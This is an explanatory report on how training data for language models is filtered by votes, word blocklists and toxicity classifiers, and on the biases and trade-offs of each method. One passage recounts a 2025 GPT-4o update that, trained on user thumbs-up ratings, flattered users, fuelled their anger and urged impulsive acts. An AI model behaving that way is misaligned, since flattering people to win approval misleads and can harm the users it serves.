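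| Text used to continue Llama's training | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular short tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Ignored long tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

Llama did 9.6 points worse on the science questions, 5.4 worse on long texts and 5.7 worse on harmful requests after training on the popular short tweets than after training on random ones. Against the original control, the gaps were 14.9, 18.7 and 20.8. Most of the apparent harm on long texts and harmful requests would therefore have come from training on almost any tweets. The evidence for an effect on reasoning is stronger, since random tweets did no more harm there than C4.

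The selection rule also combined popularity with brevity. To separate the two, the researchers selected tweets once by popularity alone and once by length alone.

| Selection | Science questions | Long texts | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Ignored | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Short | 65.2 | 73.2 | 89.8 |
| Long | 75.2 | 90.1 | 61.2 |

Popularity made a larger difference than length on the science questions (16.6 points compared with 10), but a smaller one on harmful requests (6.4 compared with 28.6). The loss of safety that seemed to come from popular posts in the experiment was therefore mostly an effect of short posts.

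The exact numbers may be unreliable. Llama complied less with harmful requests after training on popular tweets (71.2) or ignored tweets (64.8) than after training on random ones (83.1). This is odd, because a random sample contains both kinds, along with many tweets of middling popularity. Scores may vary a good deal from one training run to the next. The size of the effects also depends on how strongly training adjusts the weights. With adjustments a tenth as large, the gap on long texts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3.

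Toxicity probably wasn't the main cause of the damage. The popular short tweets had an average toxicity score of 0.052, against 0.031 for the control, so both sets were mild on average. In another version of the experiment, Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o mini sort tweets into junk (such as clickbait and conspiracy theories) and high-quality posts. The toxicity gap was wider there, at 0.054 against 0.017, yet the junk did less harm than the popular tweets had. Llama's science score was 8.9 points lower after training on junk than after training on high-quality posts, and its score for harmful requests was almost the same after either.

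### What carries over to votes

A tweet's popularity in this experiment is a poor substitute for a Reddit score because it counts every kind of attention and subtracts nothing for disapproval. A tweet with 100 likes and 450 angry replies would have counted as popular, while a Reddit post with 100 upvotes and 450 downvotes would fail any threshold above zero. A tweet's popularity also depends heavily on how many followers its author has, which has little to do with the text.

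The cutoffs are also very different. WebText's three-point minimum excluded links that almost nobody had voted for, while a popularity of 500 picked out the top 3% of tweets. OpenAI also used the votes to find linked pages, most of them much longer than a tweet, and trained GPT-2 on those pages rather than on the posts. The effects of brevity therefore matter little for WebText, though they would matter more for a corpus that included short posts or comments directly. Xing and colleagues don't extend their findings to other platforms, however, and they caution that Reddit's discussions may contain longer arguments and explanations than Twitter's posts.

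The experiment also trained a finished model further on tweets alone, whereas a developer building a model from scratch mixes social media with trillions of tokens of other text. The result is most relevant to developers who update an existing model with recent posts. It gives them some reason to avoid the most popular ones, mainly because of the damage to reasoning. It provides little evidence that selecting posts by votes makes a model more offensive, since the researchers tested compliance with harmful requests and answers to personality questions, but not how often the models insulted anyone.

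### Voting on a model's own replies

People also vote on a model's own writing when they give a ChatGPT reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, a rating that training teaches the model to increase. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because people in a small trial liked it. It began withdrawing the update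 on April 28. The thumbs-down button had not prevented the problem, since people's feedback can favour replies that agree with them. A vote on a tweet can affect whether a model trains on that tweet, but the model then learns to predict similar text, whether or not anyone would vote for it. When votes on a model's own replies serve as a reward, training changes the replies to win more votes, so a slight preference for flattery among users can make the model flatter them habitually.

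## Word blocklists: how the C4 corpus removed pages containing listed words

A blocklist filters text only by whether it contains a listed word, regardless of readers' opinions. The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers built to train the language model T5. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) describe how they made it from Common Crawl's April 2019 pages. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences or in languages other than English. They also "removed any page that contained any word" on a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene or otherwise bad" words.

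C4's filter removed any page that contained even one listed word, however long the page was and whatever the word meant there. To remove the Javascript warnings that cluttered many pages, the researchers deleted only the lines that contained the word "Javascript". They could have treated swear words the same way.

### A list made for search suggestions

The list comes from the stock photograph company Shutterstock. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) explains that the company used it to keep rude words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock chose the words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and admitted that the answer was subjective. It also invited the public to add words. The list has versions in more than two dozen languages. The Washington Post (2023), which analysed the websites in C4, counted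 402 terms in the English version, plus an emoji of an obscene hand gesture.

Shutterstock's test suits a search box, because customers can still type in a word such as "sex" that the company would not suggest. Because "sex" is on the list, C4's filter removed every page containing the word, including pages on biology and sex education.

### What the removed pages were about

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) recovered the removed pages by rebuilding C4 with and without the word list and comparing the two versions. The last row and column of this table are derived from their other figures.

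| Version | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the word list (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed by the list | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The list removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. They may have been longer partly because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a whole novel or court judgment can be removed because of one sentence.

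The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by the words they contained. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others contained hate speech, which the list was also meant to catch, but others were about medicine, religion, gaming, infant care, law and politics. The share of harmless documents was therefore below 69%, but the researchers didn't estimate it.

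To see which groups the removed pages mentioned, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 sets of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They compared how often each term appeared in removed documents with how often it would be expected to appear there if removal were unrelated to the term. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were the most strongly associated with removal. The paper ranks these associations but gives no removal rate for pages that mention sexual minorities.

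The researchers also read a random sample of 50 removed documents, apparently for each of the words "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual, though with samples this small, either figure could be off by about 12 points. Most of the removed pages in these samples were therefore the kind of text the list was meant to remove. But several of the harmless ones were about same-sex relationships, including marriage, and it is hard to write about same-sex marriage without using the word "sex".

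### Whose English the list removed

Dodge and colleagues also estimated which variety of English each document was written in. They used an existing program that had learned from 60 million tweets which vocabulary is typical of places with different racial and ethnic populations. Its categories "White-aligned" and "Hispanic-aligned" describe the language of a text, not its author.

| Variety of English | Removed by the list | Share of C4's documents |
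|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list removed documents in African American English at nearly seven times the rate of those in White-aligned English. One likely cause is that the list includes a form of a racial slur that many Black Americans have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues point out that people find this word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one, a difference that a word list cannot reflect.

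The 42% may be too high. If the program learned to associate swearing with African American English from the tweets it was trained on, it would have put some pages in that category because of the same words that got them removed. The table implies that African American English made up only about 0.11% of documents before the list was applied and 0.07% afterwards, so the list is not the main reason C4 contains so little of it.

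Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web corpora. They argue that models trained on the filtered text will work badly on text by and about minorities. That is plausible, but they did not test it by training models with and without the removed pages. They did find one direct effect on T5, which splits "sex" into "s" and "ex" because its developers took the English part of its vocabulary from the cleaned text, where the listed words no longer appeared.

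### What the list missed

The list also missed plenty of text that it was meant to stop. The Washington Post found hundreds of pornographic websites in C4, along with the white supremacist forum Stormfront and Kiwi Farms, a site known for harassment campaigns. A Stormfront page that argues for white supremacy without using any listed words passes the filter.

According to Gizmodo, Kiwi Farms supplied only 0.00004% of C4's tokens. That is about 60,000 tokens, fewer than in a typical novel. Stormfront ranked much higher, at number 27,505 of about 15 million sites.

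The Post also found more than 72,000 instances of "swastika", which it identifies as a listed word. If the rule had worked as described, the corpus should have contained none. The Post might have counted longer words such as "swastikas", or Google might have used an earlier version of the list without the word, but neither explanation is confirmed.

### One listed word on a page of definitions

Urban Dictionary puts several definitions of a word on the same page, so C4's rule can remove a definition because someone else used a listed word. The next table shows how the rule affects the four types of dictionary entry, leaving aside C4's other filters.

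| Entry | Alone on a page | Sharing a page with a definition that contains a listed word |
|---|---|---|
| "loml", explained as "Love of My Life" | Kept | Removed |
| Women, defined as "The root of all evil" | Kept | Removed |
| A neutral definition of "asshole" | Removed | Removed |
| An ethnic slur, explained by repeating the abuse | Removed | Removed |

When each entry has its own page, the rule gives the right result for the first and last entries and the wrong result for the other two. It would also keep a definition of "woman" as "a manipulative human", which Vice quotes. When entries share a page, the rule may remove such a definition, but only because another contributor swore.

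The chance of losing a page grows with the number of definitions on it. If each definition has a probability q of containing a listed word, independently of the others, the filter keeps a page of n definitions with probability (1 − q)^n. With q at 10%, a page with one definition has a 90% chance of being kept, compared with 59% for five definitions and 35% for ten. Swearing is actually concentrated under certain words, so the filter would keep pages about harmless words more often than the formula suggests. Nguyen and colleagues counted 558 definitions of "sex", and the filter would remove every page of them because the headword is on the list.

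Readers' votes don't affect the blocklist filter. If the lowest-voted definition on a page contains a listed word, the filter removes the whole page, including the most popular definition.

C4's other rules would also remove much of the dictionary. Most words have only one definition, so many pages probably fall short of the five-sentence minimum. An entry for "selfie" that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce has no full stop after its definition or its example, so the punctuation rule would delete both lines. Pages with more definitions are more likely to meet the minimum, but also to contain a listed word.

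### How much of Urban Dictionary is in C4

Published studies of C4 don't report how much of Urban Dictionary, if any, remained after filtering. Anyone could count the site's pages using *c4 urls en*, a public list of the addresses of C4's pages. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, by Hagar and Bandy, provides similar data for C4, RefinedWeb and a third corpus.

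Gizmodo lists the four largest sites in C4 as Google Patents, Wikipedia, Scribd and the New York Times, the last of which supplied 0.06% of the tokens. Urban Dictionary is not among them, so it must have supplied no more than 0.06%, or about 94 million tokens. For comparison, the 2.66 million definitions that Nguyen and colleagues collected would come to about 133 million tokens, at a guess of 50 tokens each. The real amount in C4 is probably far below the limit, because so many of the site's pages would fail C4's rules.

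Urban Dictionary now sells its entries to developers of language models. Its *Data Licensing* claims that training sets contain little of the language people use in private. The company has an interest in this claim, but for C4 it is probably right about slang that appears alongside swear words. A harmless new term such as "rizz" can disappear from a corpus if it appears on pages that also contain swear words.

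### The case for a word list

Blocklists are easier to use than votes or classifiers, because a program only has to compare the words on a page with about 400 entries and needs no human labels or trained model. *Negative words can be harmful*, a 2023 blog post, calls word lists fundamentally problematic because toxicity depends on context, but also describes them as convenient and easy to apply to trillions of tokens. The post calls Shutterstock's list outdated and recommends replacing it with another list, ToxicTrig.

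The owner of a removed page can also read the word list and find the word responsible, whereas a toxicity score of 0.83 comes with no such explanation. The same list always gives the same result for the same page, so other researchers can repeat the filtering years later. Dodge and colleagues could measure what the list did because they could rebuild C4 without it. Researchers who relied on Perspective's scores will lose that ability when the service closes.

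Fake votes cannot affect a blocklist because they do not change the words on a page, but writers can still manipulate it. An author can avoid a match by misspelling a slur, and a stranger can get someone else's page removed by leaving a swear word in the comments. On Urban Dictionary, a stranger could do the same by adding a definition that contains one.

The list probably makes C4 less toxic. *Towards Safer Pretraining* estimated that the proportion of toxic pages in C4 is about half that in Common Crawl, but this is the combined effect of all C4's filters, and the list's contribution is unknown.

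### Lists in use in 2025 and 2026

Shutterstock's list still affects language models through C4. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) lists C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb among the filtered versions of Common Crawl that model developers rely on. C4 is also available without the word-list filter, and Oumi, a software library for training models, supports both versions.

The original list is no longer maintained, according to *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, a successor that merges many older lists into one of more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its compilers say native speakers still need to check it. If C4's rule were applied with this new list, one badly chosen common word could remove millions of pages.

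Several recent projects, including the FLUX pipeline (2026) and Olmo 3 (2025), filter pages using lists of web addresses. *Common Crawl*, a glossary entry by the AI company ZeroEntropy, describes address lists as a standard early step, followed by rules about features such as repetition and then by a quality classifier. It is harder to establish who has dropped word lists, because developers rarely mention the filters they decided against.

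An address list can exclude all of Stormfront, including the pages written in clean language. But it can only keep or remove Urban Dictionary as a whole, even though the site mixes harmless and abusive definitions. DataComp-LM also blocked addresses that contained certain strings of letters. This method can separate some of Urban Dictionary's pages, because their addresses include the word being defined. It would keep the page for a harmless word whose definitions contain swearing, while C4's rule would remove it. But it would still remove a neutral definition of a swear word and keep an abusive definition of "women", since that page's address contains nothing rude.

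## Urban Dictionary's own toxicity scoring: the same definitions judged by a program

A program that scores each definition separately might be able to tell an abusive definition of "women" from a harmless one on the same page, which a list of words or addresses cannot do. Urban Dictionary now runs such a program on its published definitions and uses the scores to decide where advertisements can appear.

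### Grades in 2025, tiers in 2026

Urban Dictionary's *Brand Safety Specification* (2025) describes the site's toxicity scoring as of July 2025. The site ran its definitions through unbiased-toxic-roberta, a free toxicity classifier, using the Detoxify software library. The classifier scored each definition from 0 to 1 for each of several kinds of harm. Urban Dictionary called scores below 0.2 very low risk and scores above 0.8 very high risk. It then graded each page from A, open to all advertisers, to D, which carried no advertisements.

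By 2026, Urban Dictionary had replaced the grades with three tiers.

| | July 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | A, B, C, D | Safe, sensitive, mature |
| Kinds of harm | "15+" | 13, in five groups |
| What sets a page's label | Its worst definition | Its worst definition |
| Pages not yet reviewed | D | Mature |
| Advertisements on the worst pages | None | Possible, unless the advertiser excludes them |

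The five groups are sexual content, harassment and hate, violence, self-harm, and illicit activities. The 2025 list included obscenity, but the new one has no category for swearing. A neutral definition of "asshole" might therefore count as safe today, though the site's examples of safe words, "GOAT", "lowkey" and "stan", are milder.

Both documents are sales material. Neither gives an error rate or the share of pages with each label, so an outsider cannot tell whether 5% or 50% of the dictionary fails. According to the 2025 document, the scoring thresholds are fully documented, but it doesn't give the score that separates an A from a B.

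Urban Dictionary doesn't name the program behind the new tiers. Its 13 subcategories match those of OpenAI's free moderation service, as listed in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The number in each group is also the same, with four for harassment and hate, three for self-harm and two for each of the others. The site may well have switched to OpenAI's model, but this is an inference from the categories alone.

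### How raters' opinions become a score

The 2025 classifier was trained on comments that people had rated for toxicity. The comments came from Civil Comments, a commenting system that has since closed. According to TensorFlow, a Google software project that distributes the data, they appeared on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017.

According to *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, Unitary's description of its model, up to ten raters marked each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". Hugging Face's *civil comments* defines the label as the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, so if four out of ten did, the label is 0.4.

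Unitary started from RoBERTa, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English, and trained it to predict the labels. In this kind of training, the model predicts a score for a comment, say 0.1. If the label is 0.4, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights slightly to bring the prediction closer to the label. After training on enough comments, the model can score text that nobody has rated.

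A score of 0.4 can therefore mean that people would disagree about a text, or that the model is unsure about a text people would agree on. Like Perspective's scores, it doesn't measure severity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, rejected both Perspective and Detoxify for this reason. Urban Dictionary's 2026 page nevertheless describes its tiers by the "highest-severity content" on a page.

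Someone also has to choose the threshold at which a text fails. A lower threshold catches more abuse but flags more harmless text. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026), Becker, Jongen and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,800 texts about social groups. Language models had written the texts, and people had labelled them as hateful or not. For each classifier, they used the threshold with the best F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hateful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The false-alarm rates in this table are calculated from their results.

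| Classifier | Hateful texts caught | Other texts wrongly flagged | F1 on human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify's unbiased-toxic-roberta | 92% | 30% | 0.59 |
| Perspective | 87% | 23% | 0.48 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 85% | 16% | 0.52 |
| TweetHate | 83% | 11% | 0.66 |

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 definitions, of which 100 are hateful. At these rates, Detoxify would flag 92 of the hateful ones and about 270 of the other 900. Removing everything it flagged would lower the hateful share from 10% to about 1.3%, but three quarters of the removed definitions would be harmless. Urban Dictionary's real error rates could be much lower, since it chose its own thresholds, and ordinary definitions may be easier to judge than the test texts, which included non-hateful swearing.

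The choice of threshold mattered less for Detoxify than for OpenAI's model. Detoxify's F1 score stayed nearly level across a wide range of thresholds, while the score for OpenAI's model fell more steeply on either side of its best threshold.

### Where the specification differs from its sources

Urban Dictionary's specification says that the training data was 500,000 comments. The original paper, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), describes 1.8 million comments labelled for toxicity. Raters also marked which social groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them, and Urban Dictionary probably rounded that number up to 500,000. The figure can't have come from the first release of the data, which had about 250,000 comments according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

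The site also says that it chose one of the top submissions to a contest Jigsaw ran in 2019, with $65,000 in prizes, to reduce bias in toxicity scoring. But Unitary's model doesn't appear to have been an entry. Unitary describes a library, released in 2020, of models trained on data from this and two other contests. Its model scored 0.936 on the contest's measure, against 0.947 for the winner, which is a good result for a single model because the winning entries combined several.

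A bigger problem is that only seven of the specification's 15 harm categories match the model's toxicity labels, such as insult, threat and sexually explicit text. Four others are race, gender, religion and sexual orientation. The model has labels for some groups within these categories, such as women and Muslims, but they record whether a comment mentions a group, not whether it attacks one. If Urban Dictionary treated a high score on these labels as harm, it would penalise the harmless mentions of identity that it says it wants to protect.

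The model has no labels for the remaining four categories, which are self-harm, violence, illicit activity and legal risk. Urban Dictionary may have used another program for these, but the specification names only one. Advertisers care about such content, and Korotkova and Chung (2023) argue in *Beyond Toxic* that toxicity data alone are not enough to identify the pages companies want to avoid.

### "I am a gay woman"

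Unintended identity bias is a classifier's tendency to give harmless text a high toxicity score because it mentions a particular group. Urban Dictionary's example is "I am a gay woman". A classifier may acquire this bias because comments that mention some groups are more often judged toxic. In Borkan and colleagues' paper, raters judged 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality. A classifier that raises its score whenever the word "gay" appears will therefore make better predictions on average, even though it scores "I am a gay woman" too high.

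Borkan and colleagues measure the bias with a statistic called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They call comments that mention a group the subgroup and all others the background, and calculate three AUCs from different combinations of the two.

| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | What a low value shows |
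|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The model confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC | Background | Subgroup | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC | Subgroup | Background | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive", where "positive" means toxic. An invented example with eight comments shows why one number isn't enough.

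| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mention gay people | 0.50, 0.65 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Other comments | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.70 |

Within each row, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1. But the BPSN AUC is 0.75, because in one of the four possible pairs, a harmless comment about gay people (0.65) outscores a toxic comment from the background (0.60). No single threshold can classify all eight comments correctly, because any threshold low enough to flag the toxic comment at 0.60 also flags the harmless one at 0.65.

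The first version of Perspective's toxicity model had an extreme form of this problem. On artificial test sentences containing the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98 but its BPSN AUC was 0.43, worse than guessing. Jigsaw added harmless comments containing such words to the training data, and a later version had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. On real comments, the improvement was mostly limited to those under 100 characters, the length range of most of the added examples.

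Detoxify's contest score of 0.936 combines several AUCs, so it doesn't mean that 94% of its decisions are correct. The bias may also remain despite that score. When Becker and colleagues tested a newer set of texts, nearly every classifier, including Detoxify's, wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, such as one that began, "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". The researchers didn't find this pattern in the original study's results and suspected that their thresholds had caused it.

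### Slang and dialect

Measures of identity bias test how a classifier scores text about a group. A classifier can also give higher toxicity scores to text written in a group's variety of English, even if the text mentions no group. Unitary's identity labels include "black" but don't cover dialect, so the contest result doesn't show that the model treats African American English fairly.

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. The raters were part of the cause, since they called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them which dialect they were reading. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*,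 then trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found bias against African American English in all of them. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) reports false-alarm rates of up to 46%.

Toxicity ratings also depend on who the raters are. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to object to anti-Black language. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language agreed better with these raters than with others. A label that records only the fraction of raters who objected does not show these differences.

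More recent tests still find dialect bias. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an older model from the Detoxify family. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average identity-hate score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios don't show how many harmless texts a filter would reject, because that depends on the threshold. Ghimire argues that a seemingly neutral threshold does more harm than the biased scores.

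Newer scoring programs have a similar weakness. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during its training. These models matched human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American Language than on texts in mainstream white English, and they often gave the African American Language texts lower scores.

Nobody appears to have tested Urban Dictionary's toxicity scoring for dialect bias. Such bias could matter a great deal there because much American slang comes from African American English. If the scoring is biased, the page for a harmless new word could lose advertising because of how its contributors write.

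### Quoted insults and implied ones

Entries on slurs risk being wrongly flagged because classifiers often treat mentioning hateful language as using it. Gligorić and colleagues found this in tests of Perspective and GPT-4. When they asked GPT-4 directly whether each text used hateful language or only mentioned it, it misclassified 20% of the mentions as use. Across tests on hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of harmless replies when it had misclassified the mention, compared with 5% when it had classified it correctly. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

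Toxicity filters can also make the opposite error and miss insults that contain no offensive words. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services. All of them missed a lot of implied hate and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. Perspective missed 21% of the toxic texts from Civil Comments, which is also the source of Detoxify's training data, and 75% of those from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implied and machine-written insults.

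An entry that defines women as "The root of all evil" is more like ToxiGen's insults than a comment full of swearing, so a classifier could easily pass it, as a blocklist would. Training on comments from news articles does little to prevent this, because the raters judged whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, not whether a dictionary entry was fair.

### Language models as classifiers

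A general language model can follow written instructions about what to flag. This should suit Urban Dictionary, which could exempt definitions that explain a slur without endorsing it. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives language models a toxicity policy with a similar exemption for academic discussion, genuine questions and "direct quotes for analysis". It also has them rate toxicity from 1 to 5, which comes closer to measuring severity than a classifier's confidence does.

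In recent tests, language models have been about as accurate as small specialised classifiers. Becker and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, label the texts that people had already judged. It caught 92% of the hateful texts, the same as Detoxify, but wrongly flagged only 18% of the others, compared with Detoxify's 30%. Its F1 score of 0.865 was slightly better than TweetHate's 0.844. On another set of texts, *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) found that small models trained for the task did slightly better than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, while Perspective did no better than chance.

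OpenAI's moderation model is also built on a language model, GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. But its 13 categories are fixed, so a customer can't add an exemption for dictionary entries. OpenAI reports that the model scores 0.95 at recognising sexual content and 0.79 at recognising hate, on a measure where 1 is perfect. If Urban Dictionary uses this model, its scoring may be less accurate on misogynistic definitions than on merely explicit ones.

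Cost may decide which model a site with millions of definitions uses. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano rated toxicity better than a small open model, but used the open model because GPT-4.1-nano was nearly ten times as expensive.

### Perspective's last month

Perspective API, which produced many of the toxicity scores in earlier studies, is still running at the start of December 2026 but will close on December 31. Jigsaw accepted new access requests only until February and will not directly help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that had used or examined Perspective API. Of these, 29 had used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate the models.

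Jigsaw retrained its model without announcing every change, which made those measurements hard to compare even before the closure. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The figures that Gehman and colleagues reported for WebText and GPT-2 therefore hold only for the version of Perspective they used in 2020.

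Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can compare other tools with it in the future. Detoxify will still work after Perspective closes because anyone can download it, but its developers trained it on Jigsaw's labels, so its scores still reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

Urban Dictionary's scores can change in the same way. The site describes its current scoring system as "retrained continuously", so a page could move to another tier even if nobody has edited it. OpenAI also plans regular upgrades and warns customers that they may need to adjust their thresholds.

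### When the vote and the score disagree

Volunteers were supposed to ignore swearing when they voted on definitions, but the 2025 system scored obscenity as a harm. An entry full of swear words could therefore follow the volunteers' rules, win the vote and still keep its page from getting an A, without the volunteers or the classifier having made a mistake.

As with C4's blocklist, readers' votes don't affect the result, and long pages are more likely to fail, partly because they give the classifier more harmless definitions to misjudge. Suppose the program wrongly flags 1% of harmless definitions in each of the 13 subcategories. If the errors were independent, it would flag 12% of harmless definitions in at least one subcategory, and 73% of pages with ten harmless definitions would lose their safe label. Real errors overlap, so the true figures would be lower, but a page with hundreds of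 definitions has little chance of being labelled safe.

The scoring system labels the page of a bad definition, and the site's staff decide separately whether to remove it. A mistaken label does less harm than a mistaken removal, because the site loses some advertising but readers keep a useful entry. But labelling also leaves real abuse on the page, where a crawler can still copy it.

Developers who buy the text from Urban Dictionary get the vote counts with it, and can also get the 13 scores for each entry. They could use the scores to remove a single abusive definition and keep the rest of the page, or set stricter thresholds than the advertisers do. They could also compare votes with scores across millions of definitions to check whether readers vote offensive ones down, which Nguyen and colleagues could test on only 3,966. The result would depend on how well the classifier recognises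 abuse, and would not cover the submissions that volunteers rejected.

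## Removing toxic text from training, or adding it on purpose

A developer who has toxicity scores for Urban Dictionary's entries has to decide whether to train on the high-scoring ones. A language model learns to predict the text it trains on, and experiments on otherwise similar models confirm that deleting toxic text makes a model less likely to write abuse. But deletion also makes the model worse at recognising abuse, and some researchers have found that models are easier to control after training on more toxic text.

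### What detoxified models lost

*Detoxification* means making a language model less likely to produce toxic text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tested several techniques by measuring perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Ideally, a detoxified model would predict toxic text badly and predict all other text as well as it did before.

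On tweets in the English associated with white Americans, the techniques raised perplexity a lot for toxic tweets and only a little for harmless ones. The paper attributes part of the smaller rise to the techniques' training data, which came from online comments instead of tweets. Perplexity rose more for harmless tweets in African American English and for harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The techniques relied on labelled data with the same biases as toxicity classifiers, so they taught the models to avoid some harmless language along with the abuse.

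*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) also found that detoxified models did worse on text about minorities and text in their dialects. After strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs that still scored as toxic. Once the obvious abuse is gone, false alarms make up a larger share of the outputs still flagged, so lowering the score further mostly suppresses harmless text.

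### Identical models trained on filtered text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each, changing one property of the corpus at a time to isolate the effect of filtering. For the toxicity experiments, they started with a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list and discarded documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. They also tested the word list and an "inverse" filter, which discarded the least toxic documents, those with scores below 0.06.

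The table shows three results for each model. Toxic generation is the share of non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Toxicity detection is the model's average score on four tests of recognising hateful or offensive text, after it was trained further on labelled examples. Question answering covers about 30 sets of questions on many subjects. The last two columns give the change relative to the model trained on unfiltered text.

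| Removed from C4 | Corpus kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 | 92.2% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Nothing | 100% | 41.8% | – | – |
| Scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | 41.9% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | 40.3% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
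| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a word on the list | 78.6% | 31.8% | −1.8% | Not reported |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but discarded 39% of the corpus. Even with that filter, one in five harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

Most of the loss in detection came from the hardest tests. On Social Bias Frames, a collection of offensive posts, the strictest filter lowered the AUC from 91.2 to 89.4 (100 is perfect). On the last round of DynaHate, which contains examples designed to fool classifiers, the AUC fell from 84.2 to 75.6. A company that wanted a model for content moderation would do better with the inverse filter, which gave the best result on every detection test.

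The reason question answering got worse is less clear, but the toxic documents probably contained useful material. In C4 they were 2.5 times as long as average, and in the Pile, the other corpus in the study, books had both the most toxic text and some of the highest quality scores. Longpre and colleagues point out that the filters also left the models with less text, but the inverse filter removed more of the corpus than the 0.9 threshold did, and question answering still improved.

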